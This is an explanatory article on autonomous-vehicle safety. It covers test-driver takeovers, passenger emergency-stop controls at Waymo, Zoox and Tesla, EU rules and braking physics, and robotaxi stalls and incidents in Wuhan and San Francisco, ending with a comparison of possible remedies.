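The best-documented takeover that led to a crash happened on 19 October 2018 in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the state's motor vehicle department, one of its cars was driving itself at about 21 mph (34 km/h) in the middle of three lanes when a car on its left began moving into the middle lane to get around a lorry. The test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist doing about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just moved into that lane to overtake, and the two vehicles collided. The motorcyclist reported injuries and was taken to hospital.

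John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, claimed that the software would have done better. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), he wrote that the system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, it slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. The Truth About Cars was sceptical, commenting "Of course it would have" in *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

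Part of Krafcik's claim hardly needs a simulation. The collision happened because the Waymo car moved right, so the motorcyclist would very likely have passed it if it had stayed in its lane. It is uncertain whether the other car would then have hit the Waymo from the left, as the test driver feared. That depends on how sharply the other driver was turning and whether he would have noticed the Waymo in time. Krafcik's post does not explain how the simulation accounted for these factors, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. His account is plausible, but no outsider could check it from what he published.

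### Crashes that test drivers prevented

Waymo has also published evidence in favour of its test drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each disengagement, when the automated mode ended, the researchers simulated what would have happened if the software had kept driving. In 27 cases the simulated car touched another vehicle or a person. In two others the real car was in a contact after the takeover, and the simulated contact was moderately worse. Five of these 29 simulated contacts would have set off an airbag, and the researchers expected none to cause severe injuries.

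On these figures, test drivers prevented a collision or a minor contact about once every 226,000 miles. They were professionals whose only job was to watch the car, so a fallback user watching a film would probably have missed some of the dangers they caught. The software has also changed a lot since 2019.

In the simulation Schwall and colleagues describe, the researchers gave the recorded speed, position and sensor data to the version of the software that had been running in the car at the time, and calculated how the car would have continued. They then checked whether this path crossed anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve in an emergency, because that person might have reacted differently to a car that behaved differently. If the two still touched, they counted a contact and estimated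 its severity.

The results depend on that model. In one case, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react. If the other driver would have swerved, the test driver did not prevent a crash. The model also produces only one reaction to each situation, although real people's reactions vary. If the simulated driver reacted slightly more slowly, a near miss could become a crash, which would then count as another one the test driver had prevented. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo therefore combines simulation with real driving when deciding whether to approve a system for driverless use, as described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*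 (2020).

### Why counting disengagements does not help

A fall in how often people take over is weak evidence of progress. According to the simulation, more than 99.9% of the disengagements in Waymo's data would not have led to any contact. Since 27 would have, there must have been over 27,000 in total, and we can learn almost nothing about those 27 from the total. The total can also fall because a company chooses easier roads or tells its operators to wait longer before stepping in, and waiting longer could make testing more dangerous.

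Definitions of a disengagement also differ. Waymo counted every time the automated mode ended, for any reason, whereas some Californian rules count only certain disengagements related to safety. Crash counts have a similar problem. On the form about the motorcycle crash, Waymo ticked "conventional mode" because the test driver had already taken over. A count of only the crashes in autonomous mode would miss a crash like this, which started with a takeover.

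Wang and Zhou estimated what a person would have done before a takeover, rather than what the software would have done after it. They fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after drivers took over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the assisted period. Drivers were more likely to take over when the real car was closing in on the one ahead more urgently than the simulated human would have. This suggests that at least some of the drivers were responding to a real difference in driving. Simulating only one second requires few assumptions about other traffic, but it can't show whether the assistance would have braked in time.

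## Can a passenger make a driverless car stop?

A passenger can usually make a driverless car stop, but in most cases the car determines where and when. A fallback user can press the brake, while a passenger in a driverless taxi can only request a stop. The taxi then pulls over when it finds a suitable place, which may take a while on a fast road. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all let passengers request a stop. Of the three, only Tesla describes a control that lets a passenger stop the car in its lane, and at high speed the car may pull over instead.

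### How an emergency stop should work

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, recommends in *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) that every driverless vehicle used to sell rides to the public have an emergency stop that passengers can reach easily and use at any time. The passenger judges what counts as an emergency. The group's examples are a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence from another passenger, and outside disasters such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge.

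Suppose a passenger on a busy dual carriageway smells burning plastic and presses the button. The car should immediately start to slow down or announce that it is about to stop, so that she knows the button has worked. It then stops outside the traffic lanes if a place is immediately available, and otherwise makes a controlled stop in its own lane. It may switch on its hazard lights and wait until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to move again. If the wait could be long, the car needs a way to hold itself still that works without power to the automated driving system (ADS). It may also warn her that other vehicles could pass close by.

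The group also considered cars that stop without anyone pressing anything. A car with suitable cabin sensors might detect a dangerous situation inside and stop in its lane, perhaps after staff have looked or listened in.

A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) noted that the industry still had no consensus on how to balance passengers' control against the unexpected results of using it in moving traffic. It recommended that every driverless fleet vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. AVSC's executive director, Edward Straub, explained the two features in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The emergency stop commands the vehicle to come to a controlled halt, after which the fleet's staff may restart it. The emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have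 it pull over.

A taxi with only a call button would therefore satisfy the 2020 recommendation but not the one from 2019. A call lets staff ask what is wrong, look through the cabin camera, and avoid stopping a car on a bridge because somebody pressed a button by accident. But it needs a working connection and someone free to answer, and a passenger who is afraid of the man next to her may not want to explain the problem aloud.

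Straub compares the two features to the stop and call buttons in a lift, whose passengers also have no part in running the machine. The comparison fits the passenger's role well but leaves out the danger of stopping, because a stopped car can be hit from behind.

Because of that danger, both groups worried about people using the button for the wrong reasons. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguishes misuse, where a passenger misunderstands what the button is for, from abuse, where she deliberately defeats a safety measure to get something the designers did not intend. Someone who presses it because she has just passed her favourite bakery is probably misusing it. The suggested deterrents are warning labels, a control that needs two separate motions, and careful placement. The group did not know which would work best and called for research, which it thought might show a need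 for a policy like the ones railways have for their emergency stops.

### Cancelling or postponing a stop

The 2019 paper left open whether a passenger should be able to cancel an emergency stop once it has begun, since the stop itself may be dangerous. There is a good case for allowing it. While the car is slowing to a halt in a live lane, the passenger may realise that she pressed the button by accident, or that the smell that worried her came from a lorry ahead.

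But if she pressed it because another passenger was threatening her, he could cancel the stop just as easily. The car may not be able to detect which of them touched the screen. A car that brakes hard and then accelerates away is also difficult for the drivers behind to predict.

Some railways have dealt with a similar problem by letting the driver decide where to stop after a passenger pulls the emergency alarm. If the train is in a tunnel, where a fire would be harder to escape and fight, the driver can postpone the stop until the train is out.

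A driverless taxi has no driver to make that judgement. Remote staff could make it, but they might lose contact with the car inside the tunnel, and unlike a train driver they are not in danger themselves. The car could instead use its map to rule out stopping in tunnels and on narrow bridges whenever it can still drive, which would work without a connection. But a passenger facing an attacker in a long tunnel would then have to wait, because a rule designed for fires would apply to both emergencies.

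### What Waymo, Zoox and Tesla offer

Passengers today have a less direct way to stop the car than in the 2019 design. Waymo's help page *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" option that makes the car find a safe spot unless the rider cancels. Zoox's *Rider Manual* covers a four-seat vehicle without a driving position, and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) covers a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

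| Taxi | To end the ride early | In an emergency | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the phone app or in a menu on the car's screen | The same option, or a call to support | May call to check that everything is all right |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen | A button overhead calls support, who can have the vehicle pull over | Speak to the riders to confirm a request |
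| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app | A Stop button overhead, or the door lever pulled all the way up | May speak to the rider after a request |

According to Zoox, when a rider asks to stop, staff confirm the request over the vehicle's speakers, and the vehicle "will then pull over" at the earliest safe opportunity. This check filters out accidental presses and lets riders change their minds, but it also delays the stop in a real emergency, and Zoox warns that a call may take a moment to connect. The overhead button reaches the company's own support team, not the emergency services.

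Pressing Stop, the Cybercab's most prominent control, ends the ride, calls support and requests an immediate pull-over, so the car still looks for a place at the side of the road before stopping. Tesla describes the button on one page as for emergencies only, and on another as a way to end a ride when there is no immediate danger. A rider in imminent danger should pull the door lever firmly and completely upwards, which releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. A light pull does nothing during the ride. At high speed, such as on a highway, a full pull might make the car pull over instead of stopping immediately.

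The quickest way to stop a Cybercab begins with opening its door while it is moving. This deters casual use, and someone fleeing a fire would probably reach for the door anyway. But it exposes a frightened rider to an open door before the car has slowed down, and she has to remember that the lever is a stronger control than the button marked Stop.

Tesla's first Model Y robotaxis reserved the in-lane stop for staff. Riders had "Pull Over" and "Support" on the rear screen, while an employee in the front passenger seat also had "Stop in Lane", according to Not Tesla App's *How to Restart Your Tesla, Reboot or Reset Your Frozen Screen*. Futurism, a technology news site, describes a video in which the employee used it because the taxi, while turning towards its drop-off point, had not reacted to a delivery lorry reversing into the same space. The car stopped in time. A request to pull over would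 not have helped, because the car was already pulling over.

A control is also of little use to riders who don't know about it. InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped' Inside a Waymo* describes a man in Arizona whose Waymo circled an airport's roads about eight times while he worried about missing his flight. He phoned support, who told him which button would end the ride, and the car then stopped beside a pavement. Another version of Waymo's help page describes the option as a button on the passenger screen. In the current version, riders using the car's screen have to look under their cabin preferences, among settings such as temperature and legroom, where someone in a hurry may not think to look.

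Stopping the car and getting out of it are separate steps. A Waymo spokesperson told The Daily Dot that riders can always pause a ride and leave by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. The company was responding to passengers who claimed that staff had let them out only after they threatened to livestream the episode. Waymo disputed this, saying that the passengers had pressed the button themselves, that the car had pulled over on a 30 mph road with a pavement, and that they could have left safely at any time. Both accounts could be partly true if the passengers did not know they had to pull the handle twice.

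### What the European rules require

EU rules give passengers a firmer entitlement. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the ADS to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock once it is safe, and passengers must be able to leave a stationary vehicle through the doors or an emergency exit. If the design relies on remote staff, the regulation also requires an audiovisual link for calling them, cameras that show the cabin and the surroundings, and a way for staff to open powered doors remotely. The Commission's 2026 amendment did not change these requirements.

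The rule treats the stop request and the call separately, so a call button alone would probably not be enough. The passenger can only request a stop. The car chooses "the safest possible place" to stop, taking account of the traffic and the road. The regulation sets no limit on how long the car may take to get there, so a car that drove for another two minutes to reach a lay-by could comply.

The regulation also does not require the ADS to record a passenger's request to stop. The ADS must record each minimal risk manoeuvre with its time, place and, where appropriate, reason. But if a passenger presses the button and the car does not respond, there may be no manoeuvre to record, and an investigator would have to rely on her word unless the operator kept its own log.

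### How much road a stop takes

Once a car starts braking steadily, its stopping time is its speed divided by its deceleration, and its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The table compares a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a shuttle bus at 20 km/h.

| Deceleration | From 108 km/h | From 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | 12.5 s, 187.5 m | 2.3 s, 6.4 m |
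| 4 m/s² | 7.5 s, 112.5 m | 1.4 s, 3.9 m |
| 8 m/s² | 3.75 s, 56.3 m | 0.7 s, 1.9 m |

The European Commission wants a car to aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² in a minimal risk manoeuvre, but permits harder braking after a severe failure of the automated driving system or the vehicle. A passenger's request is not a failure, so even a passenger with a fire in the cabin would normally get the gentler stop. A full emergency stop on a good dry road can reach roughly 8 m/s². From motorway speed, braking that hard would stop the car a little under four seconds sooner.

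An unbelted passenger may be badly hurt in those seconds. To keep her in her seat during a stop at 4 m/s², something must hold her back with a force of about 40% of her weight, and at 8 m/s² about 80%. A belt can easily supply that force, but a smooth seat and a hand on the armrest probably can't. For vehicles meant to carry standing or unrestrained people, the European Commission sets a normal limit of 2.4 m/s² for braking and cornering combined, and limits how abruptly the force may build up. It accepts that an emergency may justify exceeding both limits.

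A gentle stop is usually right for a slow shuttle. From 20 km/h, braking at 2.4 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds less than five metres to the stopping distance and may save a standing passenger from a fall. The extra distance matters only if a pedestrian or another vehicle is within it. Hard braking doesn't help a passenger who presses the button because she feels sick, and it could throw her across the cabin.

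Robotaxi companies try to prevent injuries from sudden stops mainly through seat belts. A Zoox ride does not start until the riders have buckled up, and the company warns that unbuckling or standing up in a moving car can injure the rider and others, as can a laptop or another hard object on a rider's lap. If a rider unbuckles, staff remind them to buckle up and may end the ride. Tesla warns that the Cybercab might pull over or cancel the ride if it detects improper use of a belt. Someone trying to get away from smoke or another passenger may well unbuckle before thinking of the stop button, which is an argument for braking no harder than necessary. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions riders who experienced sudden stops, so belts matter even when nobody has asked the car to stop.

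On a motorway, searching for a stopping place adds much more delay than braking gently. If the nearest safe place is a kilometre ahead, the car reaches it in about 37 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a stop in its lane at the same deceleration. A passenger with a nosebleed can wait the extra 30 seconds, which is safer than sitting stationary in front of approaching lorries. If there are flames in the cabin, stopping in the lane could be the better choice. The 2019 design handles this by searching only for places that are "immediately available", but it gives no distance or time, so each manufacturer has to decide what the phrase means.

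A car's search for a safe place to stop can also frighten passengers. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit and ended up on a highway, according to a rider's posts quoted in Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. The screen showed a message that the car was finding a safe location to pull over, while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph, by the rider's estimate. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later. A passenger may struggle to tell whether a car is looking for a shoulder or has no plan for where to go.

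### Passengers who cannot use the controls

In an ordinary taxi, the driver often notices an emergency first, decides to stop and helps passengers get out. The Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025) examined what happens when passengers have to do these things themselves. Researchers from Lacuna Agency, a consultancy, and Loughborough University recruited 91 people in the English Midlands, including ten children who took part with their parents. They sought out disabled and older people and members of other groups protected by British equality law.

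Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a simulated driverless taxi, alone or with three others. Each experienced three of six emergencies: a stranger trying to open the door at a red light, a fellow passenger falling ill, a drop-off in the wrong place, a flooded road, a collision from behind, and a fire after which the car stopped but its doors wouldn't open. They described what they would do and what help they would need, and the researchers broke their answers down into tasks.

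Passengers must first notice that something is wrong and then judge how serious it is. Without a driver, they depend on the car's sounds, messages and other signals to do both. A deaf passenger could miss a spoken announcement that the car is stopping, and a blind passenger could miss one shown on a screen. The fire case helps correct the industry documents, because the passengers are still in danger after the car has stopped.

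The study was designed to find out what people need, so we can't use it to estimate how many passengers would manage to stop a real car. Each scenario lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, the researchers could repeat it, and a moderator sat in the virtual taxi to prompt people. Participants also had to be able to use public transport independently. People who can't do so might benefit most from a driverless taxi, but they would probably need more help than these participants did.

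Measures against misuse can cause problems for disabled passengers. A control that needs two motions is harder for someone with limited use of their hands, and one on the ceiling may be out of reach for someone who cannot raise their arms. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asked developers to consider such limitations but did not explain how to reconcile them with its deterrents. The accessibility company Evinced reports that Lucy Greco, a blind rider in a Zoox in Las Vegas, accidentally called support by reading the Braille label on the overhead emergency button. Putting the label beside the button would presumably have prevented this without making the button harder to press.

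### The San Francisco construction-zone ride

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. At roadworks on Highway 101, the car tried to merge, then drove through cones into the closed lane and accelerated. Slade recalled that this lasted roughly 20 seconds and put the speed at 70 mph, according to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that a highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential street.

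Slade seems to have tried to call support. "No one was picking up," he told CBS News, adding that he and his fiancée could not jump into the driver's seat or even open the door. They heard from a Waymo employee only after the car had stopped. Neither of these reports mentions him using the "Pull over" option, nor does SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), so the public evidence does not establish that he asked the car to stop. He may not have known about the option, or may not have had time to find it. Waymo's published statements about the freeway suspension do not address whether he used it, although the company could presumably check its records.

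Waymo staff may already have been involved. Slade posted a second video that, according to SFist, showed a remote operator taking over the car before the trouble began. That could have been remote driving or only remote assistance. If staff were watching, it is even more troubling that the couple could not reach anyone.

Other cars made the same mistake. Waymo suspended its freeway service and recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Seven of the Bay Area cases happened on a single day, ABC7 found. Waymo later resumed the service, but on 5 November three more of its cars entered a closed section of the same highway. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California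 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Pressing "Pull over" might not have helped Slade, because it makes the car look for a safe spot instead of stopping at once. Braking immediately at 4 m/s² could have stopped the car from 70 mph in about eight seconds and 120 metres, well before the 20 seconds were up. But the car was speeding down a lane full of construction equipment as if the lane were open, and it would have chosen a stopping place using the same mistaken picture of the road. It might have driven on to the next exit, as it did without the instruction.

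Straub wrote about emergencies "completely unrelated to the ADS's ability" to drive, and the 2019 paper's examples of fire, violence and earthquakes are of this kind. When the emergency is caused by the car's own driving, the passenger needs a stop that relies as little as possible on the system's decisions. Braking steadily in the lane with the hazard lights on comes closest. In a closed lane, with no ordinary traffic behind, this would probably have been safer than carrying on, as long as the car could still detect the workers and lorries ahead.

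## Can a passenger refuse a pull-over or make a stopped car move?

A passenger in today's driverless taxis usually can't refuse a pull-over or make a stopped car move. A Waymo rider can cancel a stop she requested, but when the car stops because of a fault, a dark traffic signal or a man standing in front of it, she depends on the software and the company's remote staff to get it moving again. In 2025 and 2026, cars in San Francisco and Wuhan stood still when people in or around them needed them to move. A car run by Waymo's former rival Cruise had the opposite problem in 2023, moving when it should have stayed where it was.

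### Why a car in doubt stops

An automated driving system (ADS) needs working sensors, software, steering and brakes to drive another hundred metres, but hardly any of them to stay stopped. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and stopping gives remote staff time to find out what is wrong. If the system can no longer track its surroundings, it can't assess the risk of continuing, so designers make it stop for almost any serious doubt.

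This reasoning assumes that standing still is fairly safe and that the danger doesn't grow while the car waits. That is often true on a city street, where traffic is slow and drivers are used to stopped cars, but not in a motorway lane. There, Kröger and Brettin want the remote operator to check at once whether the car can still reach the shoulder. Moving the car can increase the danger, since the connection may drop partway or a faulty car may swerve into a faster lane. Sometimes the operator must decide whether to move the car when neither moving it nor leaving it there is acceptable.

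To work out what such an operator would face, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of their nearly 30 reasons for stopping. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most cases the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and stop, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of the traffic rules or its own design. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, to get away from a bad stopping place. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees don't show how common each ending would be.

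Kröger and Brettin ask whether the car should make a dangerous stop at all if the operator could not resolve it. The car could drive a little further to a better place, even if this takes longer than an urgent manoeuvre should. Or the manufacturer could shrink the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude any road where the car could not stop at an acceptable risk, however well it drives there.

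Shrinking the domain would close many bridges, tunnels and elevated roads to automated cars because of a stop they might rarely make. Driving a little further seems more practical, provided the car can still detect its surroundings and steer, as it can when it has lost only its data connection.

### Stranded on the Wuhan ring road

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis run by the internet company Baidu were stopping in the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that more than 100 stopped, some in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, but there were collisions. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System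 Fault* (2026) describes a driver who ran into a stopped taxi on an elevated road and badly damaged the front of his car. The authorities held both parties liable.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu Guanggu's taxi stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He couldn't reach customer service, and about half an hour later an automated message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors would open, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. The taxi left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a 20-minute trip took him nearly two hours. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger said that the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

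Baidu resumed service in parts of Wuhan in August but had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor whom Wang quotes, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's backend system and that the driving software had not failed. Lu's taxi could evidently still drive, which fits this explanation.

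If Zhu is right, the cars could have left the ring road by themselves and waited somewhere quieter. A mandatory Chinese standard, completed in draft in June, would require something similar. Under the draft, the ADS must find a reasonable response locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). It would still make sense to end the trip soon afterwards, since nobody could help the car if something else went wrong.

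### The San Francisco blackout and the queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

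KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both put the number of stalled robotaxis above 1,500, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The higher figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, with some cars stopping more than once. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) refers to nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo said in a filing to the state regulator that this total may include ordinary waits in traffic.

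The stops did harm, whatever their exact number. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

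In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that waits like this is really level 4. He says level 3 is arguably the better label if the car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, although 70 may be the number employed rather than the number on duty at once. A simple calculation with invented workloads shows how such a system can fail.

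Suppose that all 70 are on duty, that they look after only San Francisco's 1,000 cars, and that each request takes one minute. They can then answer 70 requests a minute. If a car needs help once in every 20 minutes of driving, about 48 cars are stationary at any moment, each for a minute. Now suppose a blackout doubles the rate to once in ten minutes. Requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, and the queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the remaining ones send only 70 requests a minute. If *N* is the number of stationary cars:

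(1,000 − *N*) ÷ 10 = 70, so *N* = 300

Each car now stands for a little over four minutes (300 ÷ 70). Demand has doubled, but the number of stationary cars has risen about sixfold. The actual delays may have been worse, because stationary robotaxis also block other robotaxis, as Smith observed in pictures of the blackout. He suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could lengthen the delays further.

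Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it had improved staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers at a city hearing in March 2026. Reducing the need for help is probably more reliable than adding staff, since a company can't hire enough people to be on standby for a rare disaster.

Passengers' pleas would compete for the same staff. In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, Koopman expected remote operators to be expensive and, in some urgent cases, too slow. A natural disaster would produce many calls from distressed passengers just when the emergency services were busiest. He also warned about New Year's Eve, when staff would have to judge requests from passengers who might be drunk.

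### Held in place by a man on foot

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man who had crossed the street in front of it turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The car would not drive off while he was so close.

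The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support staff stayed on the phone but said the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. Waymo's software does not let riders take over the driving. Getting out and running seemed dangerous because the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders who had begun cheering him on distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived soon after, and their report supported Fulop's account.

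Waymo's rule is reasonable because a camera may not distinguish an attacker from a confused pedestrian or someone asking for help, and a car that pushes past people will eventually kill one of them. But the rule also lets anyone on foot hold the passengers where they are. A human taxi driver would probably have driven away, accepting some risk of hurting the man and responsibility for the result.

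Other passengers have felt safer without a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo stopped when five men on e-bikes surrounded it in Los Angeles. The men gave up after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told the newspaper that a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Waiting behind locked doors worked in both cases, but it only works if the windows hold.

They did not hold in May 2026, when two men attacked a Waymo in San Francisco with Sherman Watson inside. *Incident 1599* (AI Incident Database, 2026), which summarises a newspaper report, states that one man grabbed the bumper and the car stayed put. Remote staff declined to move it while the attackers smashed its windows, and Watson reported a possible cut from the glass. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) reports that in February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown broke a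 Waymo's windows and set it alight with fireworks. Had a passenger been in that car, they could not have waited for the crowd to lose interest.

Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence", which may well be right given that the company provided 15 million trips in 2025. But people could learn that standing in front of a driverless car is enough to trap whoever is inside.

### The Cruise crash

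On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Then it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to clear the lane when it should have stayed still. Mollman notes that the crash forced Cruise off the roads.

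The cars in Wuhan should have cleared the lane. After a collision, however, a car may not have detected where everyone is, and it would check that its path is clear with the same sensors that lost track of a person. Cruise's fix made the car more likely to stay still after a crash. Staying still exposes it to traffic from behind, but that is normally less dangerous than moving with somebody trapped underneath.

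### Escaping a fire through smoke

Koopman's case of the family fleeing a burning town is harder, because waiting puts them in more danger. Heavy smoke is outside the conditions the car is designed to drive in (its ODD), so the car stops and calls for help. If the fire is moving towards the car, nowhere nearby will stay safe, and remote staff may have hundreds of similar calls.

The family's permission would not help the car see through smoke, which hides lane lines and scatters the light from laser sensors. The car would have to creep along using its map and whatever its other sensors could still detect. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier proposals for a "µ-ODD", a set of rarely used conditions in which a car may drive with reduced abilities, for instance more slowly on ice. A smoke mode could work the same way, with a low speed limit and a clear warning to the passengers. Engineers would have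 to build and test this mode before a passenger could authorise it.

Such a mode would also endanger people outside, including firefighters walking through the smoke. A passenger might falsely claim that there was a fire to get past a road closure. The car could offer the option only if its own sensors detected smoke or heat, or if it had received an official warning for the area. It should not require both, because the warning might not arrive if the fire had destroyed the phone masts.

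Even a car that can drive through smoke may be stuck if the way out breaks an ordinary traffic rule. On 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire that closed Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, in both directions. Highway patrol officers escorted some stranded drivers the wrong way back to an exit, and one officer had to drive a Waymo out, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). Remote staff had tried and failed to free it, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

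### What each remedy would have done

Six remedies could give passengers more influence over such stops. The table estimates what each would have achieved in the four cases. These estimates are inferences from the accounts above, since nobody has tested the remedies in these situations.

| Remedy | Man at the Waymo | Wuhan | Blackout | Cruise crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cancels the pull-over | Nothing; the car was already stopped | Might have prevented a stop in the middle lane, given enough warning | Little; many cars were waiting for confirmation | Could have kept the car still, but nobody was inside |
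| Passenger asks for a better stopping place | Nothing while the man was in the way | Probably the best remedy, if the cars could still drive | Might have cleared some junctions | Harmful if it moved the car |
| Remote staff approve movement | Staff refused | One taxi moved after the SOS system responded | Staff were overloaded | A compulsory check might have kept the car still |
| Vehicle backs away slowly | Might have opened a gap | Dangerous on a ring road | Useful only with free space behind | Harmful |
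| Licensed occupant drives | Probably the quickest escape, at some risk to the man | Could have reached an exit | Could have cleared junctions | Nobody was inside |
| Passenger gets out | Dangerous | Safe for some passengers, dangerous in a middle lane | Often possible, but the car would still block the road | Nobody was inside |

None of these works in every case. Moving a car to the side would have helped in Wuhan, but it injured the pedestrian under the Cruise car. The rules for restarting should therefore depend on why the car stopped. After a collision, someone should check around and under the car before it moves. A car that stopped because it lost its connection should be free to reach the roadside by itself.

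A cancel button would be ambiguous. In Wuhan, pressing it would have meant driving on, but in the Cruise case it would have meant staying put. The passenger may also not know about the fault. Someone late for a flight could keep a car with failing brakes on the road, and a fugitive could refuse to stop for the police. The option would be safer if the car offered it only for precautionary stops, not for brake or steering faults.

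Asking for a better place is harder to abuse, because the passenger still accepts that the car will stop. She could keep asking for another place, so the car would need a limit on the extra distance. EU rules let remote staff have a stopped car moved to a better spot at up to 6 km/h, or 100 metres a minute. That speed is acceptable on a quiet street, but on a ring road, driving that slowly could lead to a collision even over a short distance.

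Remote approval is limited by what staff can see and how much time they have. Waymo's remote staff answer queries from the car but do not steer it, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Smith speculates that during the blackout the cars may have rejected everything staff could suggest. Staff who approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop checking them carefully. A passenger could falsely report an attack to make staff send the car towards someone, and an intruder in the company's network could move many cars at once.

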